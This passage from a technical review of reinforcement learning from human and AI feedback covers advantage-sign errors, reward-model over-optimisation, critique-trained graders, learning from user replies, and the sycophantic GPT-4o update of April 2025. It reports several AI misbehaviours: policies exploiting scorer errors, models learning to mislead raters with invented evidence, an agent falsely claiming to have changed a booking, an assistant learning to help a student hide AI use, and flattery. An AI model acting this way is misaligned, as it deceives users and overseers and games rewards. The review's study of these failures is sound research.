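The last answer's advantage has changed sign. This is common, because the algorithm gives a negative weight to every answer with a radius below ε, and it sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, falls below it. A sign with a small radius is easy to flip but not necessarily wrong. If the reward model is right about more than half of these answers, reversing all their signs makes the signs less accurate.

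As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model labelled the pairs that trained a smaller reward model, in place of human raters. It also compared the final policy's answers with reference answers. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter reward model for policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for larger policies. The table gives the policy's win rate against the references, with Dr. GRPO as the ordinary method.

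| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

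SignCert-PO's gains were largest where ordinary training had failed badly. With Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO reached about 56% partway through training before falling to 21%, while SignCert-PO peaked at about 62%. Stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would have recovered most of the difference, but a developer would need a trustworthy judge to identify that peak.

Ono and colleagues also counted how often an advantage had a different sign under the reward model than under the gold model. The share of wrong signs grew during training with Dr. GRPO and stayed substantially lower with SignCert-PO. Both methods used the same reward model without retraining it, so SignCert-PO kept the share lower by keeping the policy to answers that the reward model could still score reliably, not by correcting the reward model's errors.

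The method may work for a simpler reason than the theory suggests. In a small constructed example with eight possible actions, the two with the highest scores had negative true advantages and could be identified by their unusual features. Features mattered much less in the language-model experiments. Weighting answers only by the size of their advantage, and not by their features, brought Pythia 1B to 54%, about 85% of the full method's gain over Dr. GRPO. Most of the benefit came from giving less weight to answers whose reward-model scores were close to the average.

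The radius also cannot detect a mistake that the reward model makes confidently. If the reward model learned from its training data to prefer long answers, a padded answer may have a large radius and keep its full weight. The method also checks only the signs of the advantages, although a large error in one score can move the group's average and flip the signs of the other answers' advantages, as in the earlier example with four answers.

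In one experiment, the policy with more accurate feedback ended up worse, which complicates the link between correct signs and a better policy. When the reward model had trained on 2.3 million pairs, SignCert-PO did worse than Dr. GRPO at every setting. At one setting, the reward model ranked 69% of the policy's answer pairs correctly during SignCert-PO training, against 60% under Dr. GRPO, but SignCert-PO's final win rate was 43%, against 64% for Dr. GRPO. The researchers say that this reward model had overfitted, and each figure comes from a single run.

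### A scorer with old results and a scorer with new ones

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) test fresh feedback more directly in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, a paper on automating AI development. They trained a language model to propose changes to how developers train other language models, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The true reward for a proposal is the improvement it brings when somebody carries out the training. Measuring it for all 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement-learning run could take more than a million hours on high-end chips, so a second language model predicted the improvements instead. This scorer's prompt listed past proposals and their measured results, and its parameters never changed.

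The researchers compared two versions, one in which the scorer kept the same 100 results throughout and one in which they updated it. For the updates, they paused four times, carried out some of the current proposals that the scorer rated highest, and added the measured results to its list. To check the advantages, they measured the reward of four proposals in each of 60 test situations. A proposal's true advantage was its measured reward minus the average for its group of four.

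| Training step | Sign agreement, fixed results | Sign agreement, updated results |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

By step 128, the scorer with fixed results gave the wrong sign more than half the time. Of the proposals to which it gave a positive advantage, 55% were actually worse than their group's average, up from 18% at step 16. With updated results, the share was between 30% and 36% at all three steps. Random error would push sign agreement towards 0.5 but not below it. The policy had learned to write the kinds of proposal that the scorer overrated, which is over-optimisation visible in individual advantages.

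The correlation between estimated and true advantages declined in the same way. It fell from 0.69 to −0.42 with fixed results but stayed between 0.50 and 0.71 with updated results. According to the formula given earlier for the gain from a small update, further training lowers the true reward when this correlation is negative.

At step 16, both scorers were using the same 100 results and the two policies had trained in almost the same way, yet sign agreement differed by 0.10. Chance alone can apparently produce a gap of that size, so the step 16 figures warrant some caution. The later gap is larger, at 0.19, and other measurements support it.

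To remove the difference between the policies, Lin and colleagues ran a further test using only proposals from the run with updated results. They had the scorer rate these proposals twice, once with the original list of results and once with the latest one, and counted how often it ranked two proposals for the same situation correctly. At step 64, the ranking was correct 49% of the time with the old list and 64% with the new one. At step 128, the figures were 44% and 61%. Only the list differed, so the new results did improve the estimates. But the new list was also longer, and the test does not show how much of the gain came from having more results and how much from having recent ones.

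The choice of which proposals to check affected how much the final policy improved. The researchers compared three ways of using 100 additional training runs and measured the policy's average improvement in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Checking the current proposals with the highest scores gave 17.1, adding 100 older results gave 14.8, and checking current proposals at random gave 10.8. In this comparison, current proposals beat older results only when the highest-scoring ones were checked, although differences between single training runs could account for part of the ranking.

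One proposal changed how much text a small model reads before each update. The scorer had no result for this change and predicted a reward of about +1, but the true reward was about −1.5. In the run with fixed results, the change went from appearing in 30% of proposals for that family of models to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the researchers tried the change seven times at the first pause, and it made things worse in five. The scorer's prediction then fell to −1.66, and by step 64 the change had mostly disappeared from the policy's proposals.

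In the second case, random checking picked a change to another family of models that happened to work well in one setting. The scorer generalised too widely from this correct measurement and began to reward the change everywhere. The policy then proposed the change more often, although it usually did harm.

None of this feedback came from people. The pattern should still apply to human feedback, because a policy that trains against any fixed learned scorer will tend to find that scorer's errors. The size of the effects may be quite different, because a training run gives nearly the same number each time, whereas raters can be careless or disagree about what is good. The scorer in this experiment could also use a new result as soon as it appeared in the prompt, while an ordinary reward model may need many new comparisons before its scores change.

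A human version of the test would score one set of answers with two reward models, one trained on old comparisons and the other on both old and new comparisons, and check both sets of advantages against the average judgement of a large panel. No published experiment seems to have measured advantage errors with and without fresh human feedback in this way.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

The signs and ranks of advantages don't show how far apart the scores are. Suppose one reward model scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores them 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53. The signs and order are the same, but the first model's advantages are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, while the second's are one-tenth as large, so each update using the second model moves the policy about one-tenth as far.

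Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this effect through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The result applies to the true reward as well as the learned one, however accurate the reward model is.

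The researchers put every reward model on the same overall scale before comparing them, because a higher learning rate would solve the problem if all the scores were just on a smaller scale. Low variance then means that a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers this policy is likely to write, and that its scores differ widely only for answers the policy seldom writes. The same reward model can therefore help one policy and barely help another. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would enlarge the small differences along with any noise in them.

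The main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and took the true reward from ArmoRM, a published reward model. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts, but varied how many prompts came with pairs of the policy's own answers rather than answers from an existing dataset. The table shows three of the five, along with a perfectly accurate model that they made by shrinking the differences between the true rewards.

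| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfectly accurate model | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfect reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the imperfect ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one learned reward model even worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. The imperfect models lost their advantage with longer training because their policies stopped improving sooner, and some can get worse as they exploit the models' errors. Variance and accuracy together predicted the early gain in true reward better than either did alone, but the experiment included only a few reward models, one of which the researchers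 had built to have low variance.

The first three rows are also evidence about fresh feedback, and they avoid the difficulty with the growing list of results. The reward models had labels for the same prompts, so they differed mainly in whose answers were labeled. Labels on the policy's own answers raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. A benchmark built from the dataset's answers would have ranked the models in the opposite order. The comparison covers only the policy's starting point, and ArmoRM supplied every label, so the results do not show how much human labels would help as the policy changes.

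### Errors in the value model

The baseline can be wrong even when the reward is exactly right. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2024) tested the value model that PPO uses to predict how likely an unfinished solution to a maths problem is to succeed. To estimate the true value at a given step, they had the policy finish the solution 256 times from that point and counted the correct answers, which gives the chance of success to within about 0.03.

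The value model often gave high values to hopeless positions and low values to good ones. Few of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value early in training, but about 65% were by the end. In another test, the model scored five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it gave the best step the highest value only slightly more often than random guessing would.

A standard check had not revealed the problem. The value model accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in final results, which normally suggests that it has learned well. But it may have achieved this by telling easy problems from hard ones. PPO needs it to do something harder, which is to tell useful steps from useless ones within the same problem, because PPO calculates a step's advantage from the difference between the values before and after it. The errors also grew towards the end of a solution.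 Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the value model can rely on memorisation for early steps, which resemble the training data, while later steps vary more.

The proposed alternative, VinePPO, replaces the value model with the same kind of count, using fewer attempts. The policy finishes the solution nine times from each step. If three of the nine attempts started before a step succeed, and seven of the nine started after it succeed, the step's advantage is 7/9 − 3/9, or about +0.44. Each estimated success rate can easily be off by about 0.15, but the errors have no consistent direction and average out over many steps.

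Each VinePPO update took longer than a PPO update, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and about two-thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model. It then exceeded that accuracy. Nine attempts per step worked better than three, and three worked better than one. Because VinePPO and PPO differed only in their advantage estimates, these results are unusually direct evidence that more accurate advantages lead to a better policy.

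The method needs a reliable and easy-to-obtain score for every attempt. A program can check thousands of maths answers, but people could not rate nine endings for every step of every answer. A reward model could rate them instead, but the value estimates would then be accurate only with respect to the reward model's scores, including any errors in them.

### Human labels on single steps

People can also show a learner where an answer went wrong by judging its parts. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had labellers mark the steps of machine-written maths solutions as good, neutral or bad, up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Given up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, a reward model trained on these labels picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model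 trained only on whether final answers were correct.

The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the step labels do not explain the whole gap. The researchers used the reward model only to choose between finished solutions, not to train a policy.

A step can be labeled correct and still have a true advantage of about zero. Restating the problem, for example, is correct but leaves the chance of success unchanged. A policy rewarded for every correct step could increase its reward by adding such steps. A label marking a step as wrong is more informative about advantage, because the first real mistake usually lowers the chance of success.

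Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used labels on parts of answers for reinforcement learning in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators read long answers to questions and marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, factual errors and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of problem. One gave a score after every short segment, another after every sentence, and the third at the end of the answer. PPO could therefore penalise a false sentence without penalising the good sentences before it. Human evaluators found fewer errors in the resulting policy's answers than in those of a policy trained on preferences between whole answers.

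That comparison changed several things at once. The detailed labels told the reward models what kind of error had occurred as well as where, and the developers could adjust how much each kind counted. The experiment supports the approach as a whole, but nobody measured whether the advantages of individual sentences became more accurate.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Labels of any kind can mislead a learner if the person giving them cannot tell what is correct. Suppose a policy writes four wrong answers to a question and a rater accepts one of them because it sounds convincing. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The true advantages are all zero because all four answers are wrong, so training on this group can only teach the policy to be more convincing.

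Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to judge language models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning, and compared the judgements with the known correct answers. The models answered questions about long passages in one task and wrote programs in the other. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes for each judgement.

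After training, the models convinced more people but did not get more answers right. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 points on the programming task. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the tests participants tried.

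None of the remedies tested above would correct signs like these. A reward model trained on comparisons from consistently fooled raters can learn the wrong preference with a large radius, and new comparisons from the same raters would confirm it. Giving raters better ways to judge, such as more time, reliable tests or an expert's help, would address the cause.

The study has limits as evidence about human feedback in training. The rewards came from reward models on the reading task and from a few simple tests on the programming task, not from the participants. The short time limits also made participants more likely to make mistakes than a careful expert would be.

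A more serious objection came from a 2025 critique on the forum LessWrong, which reported bugs in the study's code that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. Rerunning one of the experiments with the problems corrected produced no evidence for the original claim. It is therefore uncertain how much ordinary RLHF increases the rate at which people accept wrong answers. However, the participants had already accepted some wrong answers before any reinforcement learning, and those judgements would have had the wrong sign as rewards.

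## Written comments from experts and users

Training a policy on written comments requires converting them into numbers, and recent experiments use language models to do this. Some use an expert's critiques to improve a model that scores the policy's answers, and others use the user's next message in a conversation as feedback.

### A grader that learns from critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models on tasks that have no answer key and that experts can judge well but slowly. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read proposals for AI safety research and had to plan the best first experiment for each.

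No human expert took part. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the research plans. Each wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. These larger models stood in for people who know more about the task than the policy does but cannot read everything it writes. The everyday grader was a model of the same kind as the policy, and its scores were the proxy reward, a cheap substitute for the expert's. Training went round a loop:

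1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the policy's current answers.
2. The researchers use the critiques to bring the grader's scores closer to the expert's, either by rewriting the grader's prompt or by training it further.
3. The policy trains with GRPO on the grader's scores.
4. Every 50 steps, the expert scores about 100 new answers. If its average score has clearly fallen, the policy has begun to over-optimise, and the loop returns to the first step.

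Ye and Benton stopped there because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. Graders trained on the critiques were more robust than graders given a new prompt, so with the trained graders the researchers skipped the checks and collected new critiques at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps.

The policies were also trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 answers, to find out how much they could gain. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of that gain each kind of grader achieved, and how many times fewer answers the expert had to judge.

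| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt with a marking scheme based on critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on critiques, smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Trained on critiques, larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

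A marking scheme helped the story grader but not the plan grader, which was already fairly good without one. The researchers also tried choosing which answers to critique, picking either those on which the grader's scores varied most or those whose advantages differed most between grader and expert. Neither method produced better marking schemes than choosing answers at random.

The savings still leave a lot of work for a human expert. The smallest training run on stories used 3,000 critiques before reinforcement learning began and another 1,500 in each later round. At ten minutes per critique, the first batch alone would take 500 hours.

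### Whether the words improved the advantages

Ye and Benton measured the correlation between the grader's and the expert's advantages on each prompt, then averaged the correlations. This is the quantity c in the earlier formula for the gain from a small update, with the expert's scores in place of the true reward.

One story grader learned from full critiques and another from the same number of scores without the text. Each new set of scores sharply raised the second grader's correlation with the expert, but the policy over-optimised within 200 steps and the correlation fell again. The grader trained on full critiques stayed correlated with the expert for much longer.

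Some graders learned from the critiques without seeing the expert's scores. The researchers put a critique in the grader's prompt, had the grader write its own assessment, and discarded assessments that mentioned the critique. They then trained the grader to produce the remaining assessments without the critique in its prompt. This achieved about 80% of the possible gain, as did training on critiques and scores together. A human expert might therefore be able to write comments and let the grader assign the scores.

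However, the graders in the comparison with bare scores differed in more than the expert's feedback. The grader trained on scores produced a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first. Writing an assessment may itself make scores harder to exploit. Testing a grader that wrote assessments but learned only from the expert's scores would help separate this effect from the value of the comments.

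To test the effect of fresh critiques, Ye and Benton saved the story grader from each round and trained new policies against each one from the beginning. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on stories from the starting policy, but after several hundred steps, the graders from later rounds agreed with the expert more closely. The second- and third-round graders achieved the full gain, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the starting policy's stories, did not. This suggests that critiques of better stories make a grader more accurate on better stories, although the later graders had also seen more critiques in total.

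In some rounds with marking schemes, the expert's average score fell even though the correlation was positive. Predictions based on small updates usually overestimated the improvement. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

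### Judging an answer by the user's reply

Chatbot users write unpaid comments whenever they complain, correct a mistake or ask for changes. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these messages to train OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks on a person's computer. While the assistant works on the next request, a separate judge model turns the user's reply into two kinds of training signal.

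The judge votes several times on whether the user's reply shows that the previous answer was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). If the user asks the same question again, for instance, the judge should vote −1. The majority vote is the reward for the whole answer. The judge can vote on every reply it reads, but the vote does not identify which words in the answer caused the problem.

The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a short hint, such as an instruction to check the file first. The algorithm adds this hint to the original prompt and has the policy calculate how likely each token of its old answer would now be. At each position, it considers the four tokens that were originally most likely and gives each of them the advantage

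A = w · clip( log π(token | prompt, hint) − log π(token | prompt), −C, C )

Here w is the token's share of the four tokens' original probability, and C, which was 1 in the experiments with personal assistants, limits the effect of extreme changes. The full method adds the losses from the vote and the hint with equal weight.

A vague or mistaken hint can change the token probabilities drastically, so when there are several possible hints, the algorithm selects the one that keeps the most of the originally likely tokens likely. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, learning a user's preferences took an average of about 12.5 sessions with selected hints and 16.1 with randomly chosen ones. Votes alone took 15.8, so randomly chosen hints brought no benefit. The selection rule favours hints that the policy can learn from easily, which are not necessarily correct.

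### Rescoring an answer after reading the reply

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, remove the judge and use the reply itself as the hint. The model first writes an answer y to a conversation x. After the user replies with a message o, the same model rescores its answer with the reply added to the prompt. The advantage of the i-th token is

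Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before that token. The method is called self-distillation because the model with the reply acts as a teacher for the model without it.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been one word. Suppose the comma after "YES" originally had a probability of 0.20, and its probability is 0.05 once the complaint is in the prompt. The comma's advantage is

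ln(0.05 / 0.20) = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39

The update makes the comma less likely the next time somebody asks for one word. If the complaint doesn't change the probability of "YES", that token gets an advantage of zero, so the update keeps the correct part of the answer. OpenClaw-RL's limit of 1 would shrink the comma's change from −1.39 to −1 before the algorithm multiplied it by w.

Unlike true advantages, these numbers do not average to zero over the policy's choices. Suppose the only alternative to the comma was to end the answer, and the probability of ending rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Ending the answer gets +0.17, and the average of the two numbers, weighted by the choices' original probabilities, is about −0.14. If the reply is held fixed, this offset is the same for both choices, so it works like a poor baseline and does not bias the update.

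A more serious concern is that the change in probability may not measure quality at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term, which is not an ordinary baseline because it can depend on the answer. The assumptions also require the model to interpret the user's reply correctly. A complaint is most likely to follow a bad answer, so a model that used the complaint only to infer which answer came before it would assign the bad answer a higher probability. The prompt avoids this by telling the model to use the user's future message as guidance for its answer.

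Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate an advantage only for the token the model wrote at each position. On average, this gives the same update as comparing all possible tokens, but with more noise. In a similar comparison, Wang and colleagues found that using only the written token increased the number of sessions needed from 10.3 to 31.0.

### Results with simulated users

Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, simulated all the users in Wang and colleagues' personal-assistant experiments. One user was a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, another was a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and the third was a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Simple features, such as bold text, length or phrases like "well done", determined whether an answer met each preference. The users did not state their preferences in the opening message. A method succeeded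 when its first answer met the preference in three sessions in a row.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model for all three users | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Votes and hints worked better together than separately. The memory systems, which store information about a user and add it to later prompts, did as well as training when each user had a separate model. Training did better only when all three users shared one model, perhaps because that model could also learn from the other users' sessions.

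Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested their method on simulated users with style preferences. A 4-billion-parameter model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. As in Google DeepMind's experiment, one language model both supplied the feedback and judged the answers, so the result may not carry over to people.

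### Results with real users' messages

For a more realistic test, Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 real conversations with ChatGPT from the public WildChat collection. Training on these conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval, but its score on difficult programming and mathematics requests fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

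Training Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers in the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the gains did not come from copying those answers. Many of the answers came from an older model, and users had often been dissatisfied with them.

Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta used WildChat differently in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, the model rewrites its answer using the user's feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the other, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model ranks them using a summary of that user's past conversations. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best answer to the worst.

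The researchers tested the trained models on the later conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original answer and judged which the user would prefer.

| Model | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on new answers written without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites that used the feedback | 52.0% |
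| Trained with a reward model that ignored the user's history | 47.9% |
| Trained with a reward model that used the history | 51.3% |

Training on new answers written without the user's comment produced about 70% of the improvement achieved by training on rewrites that used it. The comment therefore helped, but much of the gain came from other parts of the procedure. In a separate test, ten participants judged 50 answers each and preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

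RLHI also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback in that experiment was simulated. The researchers took incorrect mathematics solutions whose steps people had already labelled and generated messages that pointed to the faulty step without correcting it.

| Work | Real users' messages | Simulated users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | Personal-assistant experiments |
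| Kleine Buening and colleagues | General training on WildChat | Learning individual preferences |
| Jin and colleagues | Training on WildChat requests and feedback | Mathematics |

Even the experiments with real messages used people's reactions to a different model from the one being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues used replies to ChatGPT's answers. Jin and colleagues replaced those answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so a complaint could refer to a mistake that Llama had not made. In such cases, the rewrites may have corrected something that was already right. A live trial would avoid this mismatch and show whether replies remain useful as the policy changes.

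### Replies that contain no feedback

Many users make a new request without commenting on the previous answer. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify WildChat messages. Excluding each conversation's opening request, about 55% of messages were new requests, 36% gave feedback on the previous answer, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and fewer than 2% expressed praise. An algorithm that treats every reply as a judgement would therefore assign many meaningless advantages.

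Self-distillation partly avoids this problem. In one example, a user asks for an email to a colleague and then for the product of two numbers. Adding the second request to the prompt barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so their advantages are close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for a small set of examples. When they trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score still improved, to 50.7%, but less than with conversations selected for feedback. Its score on difficult programming and mathematics requests fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

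Jin and colleagues relied more on filtering. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and removed other low-quality examples. Training improved the result on users' conversations by 23.4 points with this filtering and by 2.5 points without it. The method inherits the reward model's errors because that model's scores determined which comments affected the policy.

Tests with simulated users underestimate how often real users give poor feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check whether feedback was relevant, specific, useful for diagnosing the problem and possible to act on. Feedback met all these conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of tasks with real users. For similar kinds of task, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%. Methods that do well with simulated users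 may therefore learn much more slowly from real conversations.

### Advice that applies to one request

A user who asks for a kitchen analogy may want it only for the current explanation. Rescoring an answer with that request in the prompt raises the probability of words about cooking, so after training, the model may offer kitchen analogies to people who never asked for them.

Li and colleagues try to prevent this by splitting each reply into pieces and labelling each one by how it relates to the original request. A "Fix" is something every fully correct answer must satisfy, such as a correct fact or a length limit the user had already set. A "Spec" is a refinement that only some correct answers satisfy, such as the kitchen analogy. A "Null", such as a request for an unrelated poem, gives no reliable direction for improving the answer.

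The SLIFT system trains two small sets of parameters added to an unchanged model. The first set learns only from Fixes, using self-distillation, and changes the model's default behaviour. A penalty keeps it close to the original model in other respects. The second set learns from Specs. Given a new request and the default answer, it either keeps the answer or recommends a particular change, in which case the first set revises the answer once.

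In real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the pieces of feedback as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. Only Fixes justify a change in default behaviour. The labels can be wrong, since the model that assigns them is also the one that needs correcting.

On a benchmark with simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 before training, 49.6 after self-distillation on whole replies, 51.9 after training on Fixes alone, and 55.9 with the complete system. The complete system gets an extra chance to revise its answers, so the Fixes-only version is the fairer comparison with ordinary self-distillation. The Fixes-only version also had the penalty, which may account for part of its gain.

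An experiment with Ministral3-14B, a model from the French company Mistral, tested the separation of Fixes and Specs more directly. The complete system scored 53.2. Teaching Fixes and Specs together as default behaviour lowered the score to 51.1, and discarding the Specs lowered it to 51.4. When the same model trained on feedback from real conversations, its win rate on new requests from such conversations rose by only about one percentage point, although it gained more on IFEval and AlpacaEval.

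### Polite users and users who cannot see the result

People sometimes thank an assistant that has failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how such reactions affect a small model that learns every night from its day's work. The model, which had 0.6 billion parameters in most experiments, shopped for simulated users in WebShop, an artificial online store. It attempted 30 new tasks a day, and a judge decided which attempts it would train on. Training on an attempt makes its actions more likely, so accepting an attempt has an effect like giving it a positive advantage.

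The model started with a score of about 13 out of 100. When it was trained on the true outcome, its score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own attempts, its score rose quickly and then fell, including when it could read the user's reaction. In five runs with access to the reactions, each lasting a year, the average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended at 5.

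Kongsilp then had a separate model, which stayed fixed during the run, score each attempt from the user's reaction. One version of this scoring model mistook polite thanks for approval. When a simulated shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", it gave the attempt the highest possible score. In three of five runs, the model being trained learned from one to three such failures on the first night. Its scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

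An improved reader first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single failure. The four successful runs declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though they were learning from correct examples. Kongsilp attributes the decline to having too few examples, since the stricter reader accepted few attempts.

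Across 97 two-week runs, those that learned from a larger share of failed attempts ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). This fits the idea that wrong signs damage the policy, but the result may not carry over to larger models or other tasks. In WebShop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until it ran out of steps. A few bad updates could undo that habit and reduce the score to almost zero.

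Reading reactions more accurately cannot help when users do not know what happened. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, so an agent can say it has changed a booking when it has not. Kongsilp's reader interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Even learning from true outcomes lowered the overall score on this test, so wrong signs were not the only problem.

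### Mistaken and hostile users

A user can also be confidently wrong. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user insists it is Sydney. If the model defers to the user, the probability it assigns to "Canberra" might fall from 0.90 to 0.30. Self-distillation would then give the correct word an advantage of ln(1/3), or about −1.10. A judge that measures only the user's satisfaction would also rate the answer negatively. Dividing the reply into pieces might not help, because the model could label the false correction as a Fix.

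Hostile users could exploit the same weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that people could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated conversations, and that their method cannot distinguish harmful from useful feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to rescore the answer, so that the model interprets replies in light of them. The reward-model filter in RLHI can also reject rewrites that follow harmful advice, but only if the reward model detects the harm.

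Feedback can be harmful without looking hostile. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, the simulated student wanted to hide that he had used AI for his homework, and the assistant learned to help. Training one model for several users gave the best results in those experiments, but it also allows one person's harmful feedback to change the answers that everyone else receives.

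## Users' reactions as reward in GPT-4o and Cursor Composer

Most users never explain what was wrong with an answer, but many react to it by pressing a thumbs-up, leaving a heart, or keeping or deleting code that an assistant wrote. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have all turned such reactions into rewards. A reaction mostly shows whether the user was pleased at the time, and users can be pleased with a bad answer.

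### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

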